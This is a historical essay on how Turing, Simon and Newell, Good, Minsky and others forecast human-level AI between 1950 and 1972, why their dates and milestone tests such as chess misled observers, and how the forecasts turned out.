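# Early forecasts of human-level AI by the year 2000, and why chess and other milestone tests misled observers

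## Computers and the idea of human-level intelligence in the 1950s

A machine with human-level intelligence could do roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people do, about as well as people do them. Between 1950 and the early 1970s, several founders of computing and artificial intelligence (AI) predicted that machines would reach this level within decades, and some expected it by the end of the century. Their definitions varied, so two predictions for the same year could refer to different events. Observers followed progress mainly through single achievements that seem to require general intelligence in a person. The best known was winning at chess, and another was the imitation game, a written question-and-answer test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. By the end of the century, a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but no machine had reached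 human-level intelligence.

### The machines of 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) compared the digital computer to a human clerk who calculates with pencil and paper and follows a book of rules. The machine has three parts: a store that holds the figures and the rules, an executive unit that carries out single operations such as multiplication, and a control that takes the instructions in the right order. Some instructions are conditional. For example, if a certain position in the store contains zero, the machine jumps to one instruction, and otherwise it carries on with the next. A short list of instructions can produce a very long calculation because the machine can repeat the list until some condition holds.

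The computer then working at Manchester had about 2<sup>165,000</sup> possible internal states. Turing defined storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of that number, which gives about 165,000 binary digits, or about 20 kilobytes. He noted that a hundred sheets of paper, each with fifty lines of thirty decimal digits, would hold about as much as three Manchester machines. Based on his figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, storing its text would have taken about 12,000 Manchester machines. In 1956, only a few hundred computers existed in the world, each the size of a room, according to Judith Hertog in *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*.

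Such a small machine interested people who thought about minds because of a theoretical property that Turing called universality. He considered machines that jump from one definite state to another, such as a wheel that clicks through three positions and lights a lamp at one of them. If a machine of this kind has a finite number of states, a table can list the next state for every present state and input. A clerk could use the table to work out the machine's behaviour, and so could a digital computer. With enough storage and speed, one computer can therefore reproduce the behaviour of any such machine, and it needs only a new program to switch from one job to another.

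If some machine of this kind could type the answers that a person would give to a stranger's questions, then a large enough ordinary computer could be programmed to do the same. Turing conceded that the nervous system does not move by definite jumps, since a small error in the size of one nerve impulse can make a large difference to the next. He replied that a questioner who saw only typed answers could not take advantage of this. He concluded that the problem "is mainly one of programming", and he thought it unlikely that engineering would fall short of what was needed.

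Universality guarantees that a program exists if a table of the right kind could describe the behaviour, but it does not provide a method for finding the program or an estimate of how long the search will take. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views and was unsure where to begin. He reported that many people favoured starting with a very abstract activity such as chess. He recommended trying this and also giving a machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teaching it English as one teaches a child.

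### The Dartmouth workshop

Five years later, four researchers in the United States based a research plan on much the same assumption. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) proposed "a 2 month, 10 man study" for the summer of 1956. John McCarthy, who taught mathematics at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, chose the name "artificial intelligence". Marvin Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had founded information theory. They conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and they thought a well-chosen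 group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. They agreed with Turing that the major obstacle was programming. Existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.

The proposers also needed a working definition of their subject. Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, quotes them as defining the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. This definition was practical but carried a risk, because it applies to one piece of behaviour at a time. A machine can satisfy it on a single task whether or not it can do anything else that a person who performs that task can do.

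The workshop was loosely organised. Solomonoff uses participants' notes to date it to about eight weeks, from around 18 June to 17 August 1956. The notes name twenty people who came, but only three to eight attended on a typical day, and only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. The daily sessions had four participants throughout the fifth week. Most people talked about their own projects. On 7 August, with ten days left, McCarthy was still asking the others whether chess might serve as a common project. The group did not produce the collective results the organisers had hoped for, although many historians date the start of AI as a research field to that summer.

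### What the Logic Theorist proved

The program that seemed to support the Dartmouth conjecture came from outside the organising group. Allen Newell and the systems programmer J. C. Shaw worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Herbert Simon was a professor in Pittsburgh. Simon (1997) recalled in his memoir *Allen Newell* that a simulated air-defence station had first shown them what computers could do besides arithmetic. Newell and Shaw needed artificial radar pictures for the station, so they programmed a calculator to print maps with symbols for aeroplanes. The three men then set out to write a chess program, turned to geometry, and settled on logic. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) write in *In Pursuit of Mind* that they chose logic partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics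 from logical axioms.

They called the result the Logic Theorist. It tried to prove theorems from the second chapter of *Principia*, which deals with statements joined by words such as "not", "or" and "implies". The program usually worked backwards from the theorem, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would lead to it in a few permitted steps. Many steps were possible at each point, and the program chose which to try using heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing the best answer.

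The proof of Theorem 2.01 is an example of the program's reasoning. The theorem states that if P implies its own denial, then P is false. The program starts from the axiom "if A or A, then A" and substitutes "not P" for A, which gives "if not P or not P, then not P". *Principia* defines "P implies Q" as "not P or Q", so the program can replace "not P or not P" with "P implies not P". The result is "if P implies not P, then not P", which is the theorem.

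Sources disagree about when a computer first ran the program successfully. Laird and Rosenbloom report that Simon worked through the program by hand on 15 December 1955 and that a computer produced its first proof, of theorem 2.01, on 9 August 1956. Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, puts the first machine proofs in late 1956 and early 1957, but he repeats in his introduction the common account that Newell and Simon arrived at Dartmouth with a working program. McCarthy had expected them there for the first two weeks, in June. If they kept to that plan, they brought a detailed design and a set of hand simulations, in which students and members of Simon's and Newell's families had played the parts of the program.

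In January 1956, according to a former student whom Shrager cites, Simon told his class that he and Newell had invented "a thinking machine" over Christmas, although no computer had yet run it. In a letter to Simon dated 2 November 1956, excerpted in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 3086* (2004), Russell said he was willing to believe that a machine could do everything in deductive logic. This was a large concession, but it covered only deductive logic. In runs on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer in 1957, the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than the published one, which delighted Russell when Simon showed it to him.

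The program failed to prove 14 of the 52 theorems, in most cases because it ran out of time or storage. Shrager got a 1963 version of the code running again on a modern laptop, with a cap on the effort spent on each theorem, and it proved 16 of 23. The theorems it failed to prove included 3.24, which states that P and not-P are never both true.

The logician Hao Wang gave a stronger reason for caution. Newell, Shaw and Simon had defended heuristics partly by pointing to one automatic procedure that would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang (1960), in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, described a different automatic procedure that proved the theorem in about three seconds, compared with twelve minutes for the Logic Theorist. His program wrote each theorem with an arrow, which meant that if everything on the left was true, then something on the right was true. It then removed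 the logical words one at a time by fixed rules. It removed a "not", for example, by moving the denied statement to the other side of the arrow. When only letters remained, a line was valid if some letter appeared on both sides, and the theorem was proved if every line was valid. The program proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, and more than 200 from the first five chapters in about 37 minutes, most of it spent on input and output.

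Wang ran his program on a different computer, so the times do not compare the methods alone. He foresaw the objection that the comparison was unfair because the two approaches were basically different, but he thought it still exposed a fundamental inadequacy in the Logic Theorist's approach. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1957), in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine*, had presented their program as a case study in problem solving, and they wanted it to search for proofs roughly as people do. Wang's faster method takes little away from the program's value as a study of human thought, but it greatly weakens the program as evidence that machines were approaching human intelligence, because it showed that a routine with no insight and no selective search could do the same task better.

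### Narrow systems, general ability and proxies

Laird and Rosenbloom point out that all the methods and knowledge in the Logic Theorist were specific to one branch of logic. It was a narrow system, meaning a program that performs well in one domain but must be rebuilt to work in others. General ability is competence across many tasks, including unfamiliar ones. The program's makers recognized the difference, and in 1957 they began work on a successor, the General Problem Solver, which was meant to handle many domains. It solved problems in several, but Simon explained that for each one, someone first had to supply a representation of the problem, a set of permitted operations, and information about which operation would reduce which kind of difference between the current state and the goal. Its generality therefore came partly from the people who prepared the problems.

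Few observers could inspect a program's workings in this way, so most needed a simpler sign of the field's progress. A milestone test is a single achievement, such as beating the world chess champion, that people treat as a sign of how near human-level intelligence is. It serves as an easily measured proxy for something that is hard to measure directly.

A proxy can work well in one setting and fail in another where something has cut its link to the thing it stands for. A used-car buyer cannot easily measure engine wear, but mileage is a fair guide to it because driving adds miles and wears the engine. Glossy paint is a worse guide. It may be some evidence of a sound engine if the car is still with its first owner, since people who polish their cars often have them serviced too. It is almost no evidence on a dealer's forecourt, because the dealer can polish the paint and leave the engine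 alone. Similarly, proving the theorems of *Principia* is good evidence of other abilities in a student, who can almost certainly also read a newspaper and find the way home, but not in Wang's program, which could prove the theorems but do neither of those things.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast that others can check needs an event, a date and a degree of confidence. The event must be definite enough that people who disagree about most other things can agree on whether it has happened, and the date fixes when to check. The degree of confidence matters because a single miss proves little. If a forecaster gives many events an 80 per cent chance each, about four in five should occur, and only a run of results can show whether the figure was sound. Turing's forecast about the imitation game had a precise event and an approximate date, "in about fifty years' time", but its only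 indication of confidence was the words "I believe".

A forecast is hardest to judge when the event it predicts is vague. Suppose someone in 1960 had given an 80 per cent chance that computers would master translation by 1980. Suppose that in 1980 the best program translated weather bulletins from English into French well enough to print, but garbled every novel. The forecaster could point to the bulletins and a critic to the novels, and the wording of the forecast would not settle who was right. A stricter forecast might have specified ten newspaper articles, chosen at random, and a panel of five translators, at least three of whom had to find all ten translations fit to print. Both sides would then have had to accept the same verdict. However, the stricter forecast would test only the translation of ten newspaper articles, which is a proxy for mastery of translation.

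The early forecasters of human-level intelligence faced the same difficulty. Why were their dates wrong, and why did the tests people used to track progress, especially chess, fail for so long to show this?

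## What the early forecasts said and how they turned out

### Turing in 1950 and 1952

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator types questions to two hidden parties, a person and a machine, and must say which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the two correctly after five minutes. The machine therefore had to mislead only about three interrogators in ten for that long. Guessing alone would give an interrogator a 50 per cent chance. This forecast was narrower than the one people often remember, that a machine would pass his test by the year 2000.

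Turing also specified that the computers would have a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits, which is about 125 megabytes and roughly 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester machine. By 2000 the disk in an ordinary home computer held many times as much, so hardware did not prevent the forecast from coming true. The conversational part of the forecast failed, because no program had reached Turing's figure by 2000. In 2014 people were still arguing about whether a much-publicised program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy named Eugene Goostman had passed Turing's test. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot denies that it did.

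In the same passage Turing predicted that by the end of the century "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". A poll would have been the right way to check this forecast, because it concerns what people say and accept, although Turing had opened the paper by dismissing as absurd the idea that a Gallup poll could settle whether machines think. By 2000 many people remarked casually that a computer was thinking, but many philosophers would still have contradicted anyone who meant it literally. Without an agreed measure, one can defend either the view that the forecast came true or the view that it failed.

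Turing gave a much later date in January 1952, in the BBC radio debate *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), which survives only as a script. He said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in a test with "no questions barred", a phrase supplied by the mathematician Max Newman. Because Turing set no upper limit, only a machine that succeeded before 2052 could prove him wrong. Whether chatbots have already done so depends on how strictly the test is run.

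Proudfoot cites this remark to argue that it is a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around 2000. That is fair for an unrestricted contest, but Turing did make the more limited forecast in 1950. It is also unclear why the two dates differ. The 1950 game already let the interrogator raise almost any subject, including sonnets and chess problems, so a restriction on topics cannot explain the difference. Turing may have thought a machine could survive five minutes with average questioners far more easily than a long session with determined ones. He may also have become more careful. Archibald Clow, a BBC producer who met him in 1950, suspected that a poor reception for the paper was making him "excessively cautious".

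### Simon and Newell's four predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk, written with Allen Newell, to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to management decisions. The society's journal printed it early in 1958, and the economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces long extracts. Simon said he was "willing to make" four predictions. He gave each of them ten years, so they fell due in 1967, or in 1968 if one counts from publication:

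1. A digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

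Simon forecast human-level intelligence a few sentences after these four predictions, when he said that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He expected this "in a visible future" but gave no date, so a reader who wanted to check his expectations for general ability could use only the four narrower predictions.

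The chess prediction missed its deadline by thirty years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, although the match was not for an official title (Sullivan, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, 1997).

Sullivan scored the predictions largely from memory in a mailing-list post. The closest match he could think of for the theorem prediction came from 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago solved the Robbins problem. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins had asked whether a certain short set of equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The program proved that it is, after some of the century's best mathematicians had tried and failed. This was an important new result, but Simon and Newell had predicted that a computer would both discover and prove a theorem, and here a person had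 posed the question sixty years earlier. The other cases Sullivan mentioned, such as the theorem that four colours are enough for any map, needed human thought as well as computing. The Logic Theorist's short proof of theorem 2.85 does not count either, because the theorem was already in *Principia Mathematica*. If proving an important new theorem is enough, the prediction came true almost thirty years late. If the computer also had to discover the theorem, the prediction had still not come true when Sullivan wrote.

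The music prediction is harder to score because something close to it had already happened. Simon told his audience that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was composing music, he believed in the counterpoint of the Renaissance composer Palestrina, and that a competent judge had found the results "aesthetically interesting". The prediction went further only in requiring that critics find considerable value in a computer's music. Simon and Newell did not say how many critics were needed, or whether the critics should know that a machine had written the piece. Sullivan named no achievement that matched the prediction and asked other members of the list to suggest one. There is no good evidence that the prediction had come true by 1967, but its wording is loose enough that a defender could claim success on very little evidence.

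The evidence about psychology is better. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein examined the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies. The centre was a likely place to find early converts, since its co-founder George Miller favoured the new approach and it had its own computer. But they found few papers or symposia on computer simulation in the reports from the 1960s, and as late as 1969 the centre ran no simulations of thought. The computer was part of the trouble. It ran for 83 hours in an average week in 1965–66, and staff spent 56 of those hours on debugging and maintenance.

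Simon also had little success in his own department. He, Newell and a colleague had federal money for computer simulation from about 1961, but he recalled that most of the younger psychologists they tried to recruit "did not become believers". The prediction had failed by its deadline. Gigerenzer and Goldstein date wide acceptance of the view that thinking is a kind of computation to the years after personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s. This was only a partial success for the prediction, because a psychologist can hold that view without writing a theory as a program, so its popularity does not show that most theories had taken the predicted form.

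Critics at the time complained about the language as well as the dates. The mathematician Richard Bellman wrote in 1958 that it was "irresponsible" to describe machines as thinking, learning and creating without carefully defining those words. Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to people, but they gave Bellman no way to test whether a machine was doing any of these things.

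Simon never retracted the predictions. In September 1998 William Rapaport, who taught computer science at Buffalo, emailed him to ask where the chess prediction had appeared in print (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Simon gave the reference and added that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that, in the same position, he would make them again for the same reasons.

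Simon did not explain what he counted as success. All four predictions included the phrase "within ten years", and by 1967 none had demonstrably come true. His verdict holds only if the deadlines did not matter, but without them the audience of 1957 would have learned much less from the predictions. He could fairly have said that he and Newell had identified things computers would eventually do. Deep Blue had won the year before his verdict, the Robbins proof was two years old, and computer models of thought had become influential in psychology.

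### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's best-known forecast dates from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, is unsure whether Simon was predicting human-level intelligence by 1980. The quoted words alone look like such a prediction, but Simon went on to list kinds of work that people would keep.

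The list follows from the economic principle of comparative advantage, which says that each party should do the work at which it is relatively best, even if the other party is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or clean two rooms, while a person can process ten invoices or clean one room. The machine is faster at both jobs, but in the time it takes to clean a room it could process 50 invoices, while the person could process only ten in the time they take to clean one. It is therefore more productive to leave the cleaning to the person. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in three kinds of work: handling rough and irregular surroundings, as the driver of an earth-moving machine does; solving some problems that nobody had reduced to a routine; and providing services that depend on meeting people face to face.

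The passage softens the forecast less than it may seem to, because comparative advantage explains who would do the work even when machines can do all of it. Simon himself separated the two questions, writing that "technologically" machines would be able to do any work and that "economically" people would keep some of it. The passage does show that he expected the machines of 1980 to be relatively poor, or relatively expensive, at certain jobs, so he was not predicting a machine that would match people equally well at every job.

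The forecast was wrong on either reading. Muehlhauser quotes the AI historian Daniel Crevier, who wrote that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine "seemed no closer than at the end of the 1960s". Simon's list of jobs for people proved more accurate than his famous sentence, because machines remained clumsy for a long time in the rough surroundings he described.

### Good's moving dates

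The British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good returned to the question four times in eleven years. Unlike most other forecasters, he gave odds or margins of error for several of his dates. Muehlhauser collected the passages.

In 1959 Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". This gives a central date of 1979 and a range from about 1972 to 1989. The guess applied only if people built such a machine within the next hundred years, which Good called "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Once a machine could design a better one, he expected an "explosion" in which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology.

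By 1962 Good had a single date, 1978, which he offered "for what it is worth", and a cost estimate of 10<sup>8.7 ± 1.0</sup> dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, a machine equal to a human baby would cost many times as much, and one equal to a baby Newton a little more. People would then educate the machine and ask it to design its successor.

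In 1965 I. J. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He defined this as a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is a higher standard than human-level intelligence. In 1970 he estimated that it would arrive "c. 1994 ± 10", or between 1984 and 2004.

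Good's central date moved from 1979 to 1994, so the machine was about as far off in 1970 as it had been in 1959. Some of the shift may reflect a change in what he was forecasting, since a useful artificial brain is a lesser achievement than a machine that far surpasses everyone. That cannot explain all of it, because the forecasts of 1959 and 1962 already included machines that would take over the hardest scientific problems. No such machine had appeared by 2004, by which time every range Good gave had ended. His 1965 forecast is the hardest to fault because he claimed only better than even odds.

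### Minsky, and the quotation in *Life*

Marvin Minsky's forecasts from the 1960s have less precise dates. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view. Machines had not done so when he died in 2016, but he had claimed only that it was possible.

At a panel discussion the same year, Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. He was also ready to bet that with the right program the 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Laboratories, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Minsky had given no date for either claim.

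Minsky made a firmer forecast in 1967. He wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved." If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. The words "few" and "substantially" leave some room for argument, but the forecast was still wrong, because machines in the mid-1990s could not hold an ordinary conversation or find their way around an unfamiliar house.

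A more extreme forecast appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970, when the reporter Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in "from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and within months it would teach itself to genius level. Writers still cite this as the classic case of early overconfidence, but Minsky denied having said it.

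Muehlhauser gives reasons to doubt the quotation. According to Crevier, Minsky vehemently denied the statement as soon as he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. The historian Pamela McCorduck also reports a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. The article was mainly about Shakey, a robot at Stanford Research Institute. Raphael said Darrach described watching it hurry from office to office, though nobody had shown him this because the laboratory was changing computers at the time. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, although Crevier says it could barely get down a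 straight corridor.

The denials are also open to doubt, because the people who disowned the article had been embarrassed by it. Muehlhauser could not find a copy of Minsky's rebuttal, so nobody can now check which statements it denied. Minsky later said he had really agreed with John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981. Others in the field reportedly had similarly short timetables. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build "a fully intelligent machine in a decade". Darrach, whose reporting is unreliable, also wrote that other researchers thought Minsky's dates were wishful and gave 15 years instead.

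On balance, the quotation should not count as Minsky's forecast. The article contains documented errors, and three to eight years is far shorter than the generation he had allowed in his book three years earlier. Leaving the quotation out does not make him a cautious forecaster, because no one disputes that he made the 1967 prediction, which also failed.

### More cautious forecasters

The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider published a different kind of forecast in his widely read 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis", which Muehlhauser quotes. Licklider wanted people to set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work in between. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not be able to do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. He took this to leave about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen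 to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". Counting from 1960, machines might make the human partner unnecessary as early as 1975 or as late as 2465. A forecast with such a wide range could hardly be wrong, but it supported his practical conclusion that the partnership was worth building in either case.

Claude Shannon signed the Dartmouth proposal in 1955, but in a 1963 article he expected much less than Simon or Minsky. He predicted "remarkable advances" within ten or twenty years in programs guided by rules of thumb. He did not expect spectacular results in that time from attempts to imitate the brain's nerve cells, unless there was a real breakthrough in neurophysiology. He thought machines that might outsmart people and take over were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. His forecast about artificial nerve cells held up well. Muehlhauser notes that funding for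 that research dwindled to almost nothing after 1969. But Shannon also warned in the article that prophecies about technology are usually too conservative.

Despite his hopes in 1963, McCarthy ended up close to Licklider's position. In a 1977 article, he said AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and would take "five to 500 years".

The table lists the individual forecasts. The dates are those that the wording implies.

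| Forecaster and year | Event | Date | Stated confidence | Where the wording comes from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Average interrogator right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | "I believe" | Turing | Missed |
| Turing, 1950 | People speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction | End of the century | "I believe" | Turing | No agreed measure |
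| Turing, 1952 | Machine stands a chance with "no questions barred" | 2052 or later | None | IEEE Spectrum | Date not yet reached |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | "Willing to make" the prediction | Sullivan | Thirty years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | As above | Sullivan | Missed; nearest match by 1997 was the Robbins proof of 1996 |
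| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Critics accept computer music as having considerable value | 1967 | As above | Sullivan | Not shown; wording too loose |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most psychological theories take the form of programs or statements about them | 1967 | As above | Sullivan | Missed; partial success later |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Machines handle the full range of human problems | "Visible future" | None | Conversable Economist | No date to check |
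| Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any human work | 1980 | None | Muehlhauser | Missed |
| Licklider, 1960 | Machines alone do much thinking of military significance | 1980, or as late as 2465 | Very wide range | Muehlhauser | Range too wide to fail |
| Good, 1959 | "Really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | "Odds on" within a century; range assumes this | Muehlhauser | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Machine that designs its successor and takes on the hardest science | 1978 | "My guess" | Muehlhauser | Missed |
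| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | "More probable than not" | Muehlhauser | Did not happen |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Ten years either way | Muehlhauser | Missed |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" | "May" | Muehlhauser | Not in Minsky's lifetime |
| Minsky, 1967 | Problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | About 1992–1997 | "I am convinced" | Muehlhauser | Missed |
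| Attributed to Minsky, 1970 | Machine with average human general intelligence | 1973–1978 | "Quiet certitude", according to Darrach | Muehlhauser | Did not happen; Minsky denied saying it |
| Shannon, 1963 | No spectacular results from imitating nerve cells | Until 1973–1983 | "I do not expect" | Muehlhauser | Broadly right |

### The 1972 survey

These forecasts come from fewer than ten people. The earliest known survey of a larger group was taken in 1972. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, summarised it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in *Nature* that February. The 67 respondents, British and American computer scientists working in or near his field, were asked, among other things, how many years it would take to build a computing system "exhibiting intelligence at adult human level".

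Muehlhauser gives the results from a clearer table published later in 1973. Of those who answered, 27 per cent expected such a system within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years, the longest option available (the figures total 101 because of rounding). The first two periods ended in 1992 and 2022 without a machine that could do the whole range of what an adult can do.

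The year 2000 was 28 years away at the time, so it fell inside the middle band. Between 27 and 59 per cent of the respondents therefore expected human-level machines by then. If the answers in the middle band were spread evenly over its thirty years, the total would be about 36 per cent. The true figure is unknown, but the survey doesn't support the idea that computer scientists agreed on the end of the century. More than four in ten thought that human-level machines would not arrive until after 2022.

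AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie wrote very little about the poll's method and that it is unclear whether he ran it himself. It also says almost all the participants expected a wait of more than twenty years, which is hard to reconcile with the 27 per cent unless most of that group answered exactly "twenty years". The respondents do not seem to have had a chance to say how confident they were. Michie wrote that such predictions lacked an objective basis and that one could only record samples of subjective opinion.

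Researchers might have predicted shorter timelines in 1960, when nobody ran a survey, than they did in the 1972 poll. By 1972 the chess and theorem deadlines had passed, and Muehlhauser reads several histories as showing that most researchers recognised the difficulty of the problem by the early to mid-1970s. In the same year as Michie's article, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, described machines as "still remote" from human-level thought.

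For those earlier years we have only the forecasts that people chose to publish, and optimists may have been more inclined to publish. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI papers did not mention how soon human-level machines might arrive. He also found no clearly pessimistic forecaster among the early AI scientists apart from Shannon. Those who gave no forecast may have had doubts, or may not have thought about the question. Shannon gave some evidence of the range of opinion in 1961, when he recalled a chart on which his friend Ed Moore had arranged computer scientists by how far they believed that machines could think. It ranged from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who thought computers were already doing something close to thinking. Moore had placed Shannon slightly towards the believers.

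## How the forecasters arrived at their dates

### Turing's arithmetic

Near the end of his 1950 paper, Turing supported his fifty-year forecast with a calculation. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits. He leaned toward the lower figures and supposed that people use most of this capacity to store visual impressions and only a very small fraction for higher kinds of thinking. He therefore said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> digits to play the imitation game, "at any rate against a blind man".

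A store of 10<sup>7</sup> digits was already practicable, so engineers had to improve on it a hundredfold. Turing thought they probably did not need to make computers any faster, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells. That left the program. Turing wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, and sixty people working at his pace every day for fifty years would write

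60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> digits.

This would just fill the store, if "nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

The fifty years are an input to the calculation, so the date does not come from it. By the same reasoning, 600 programmers would need only five years. The calculation does show that the job, at 3,000 person-years, was large but not absurd, provided the programmers knew from the start what to write.

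Storage grew as Turing expected, and ordinary computers passed 10<sup>9</sup> digits well before 2000. But he may have underestimated how much storage a program would need. The programs that now hold a typed conversation best are large language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A small one has about seven billion adjustable numbers, which at sixteen binary digits each take up about 10<sup>11</sup> digits, a hundred times Turing's figure. A smaller program may be possible, so this does not prove him wrong.

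His assumption about speed was mistaken because he compared one component with one nerve cell and ignored how many of each work at the same time. Claude Shannon pointed out in 1961, in remarks that Muehlhauser quotes, that computers generally did one small operation after another, whereas a large fraction of the brain's nerve cells are active at any moment. The brain has about 86 billion nerve cells. If one in a hundred is active at once, they carry out 860 million operations in the time a single component a thousand times as fast carries out 1,000.

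The claim that the rest was programming failed for another reason. Nobody could describe in enough detail how a person keeps up a conversation, so sixty people could not have known which 10<sup>9</sup> digits to write. Language models get their billions of numbers from a training procedure, not from programmers.

### Educating a child machine

Turing wanted a quicker method than using sixty programmers. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", and hoped something like it would be easy to program. As a first approximation, he assumed the education would take about as much work as a human child's.

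Turing did not expect anyone to get the child program right at the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one version, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He likened this to evolution, with changes to the program as the mutations and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

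Turing also considered how to teach such a machine. Its builders could make it less likely to repeat what it had done just before a punishment, and more likely to repeat what it had done before a reward. But rewards and punishments carry very little information. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to have another way to communicate, such as a symbolic language for giving orders. He had taught one simple child machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

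Language models support part of this proposal, since a fairly short program acquires most of its abilities through training. But they learn from far more text than any child could read, so Turing's assumption about the amount of education was wrong for them. He did not separately estimate how long this approach would take.

### Good's lizard and his budget

In a 1962 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, I. J. Good called a baby "a very complicated 'device'", the product of billions of years of evolution, only a million of them in human form. If evolutionary time measures difficulty, the specifically human part accounts for less than a tenth of one per cent of the work. This explains why Good thought the main difficulty was making a small lizard, and that a baby Newton would be little harder to make than an ordinary baby.

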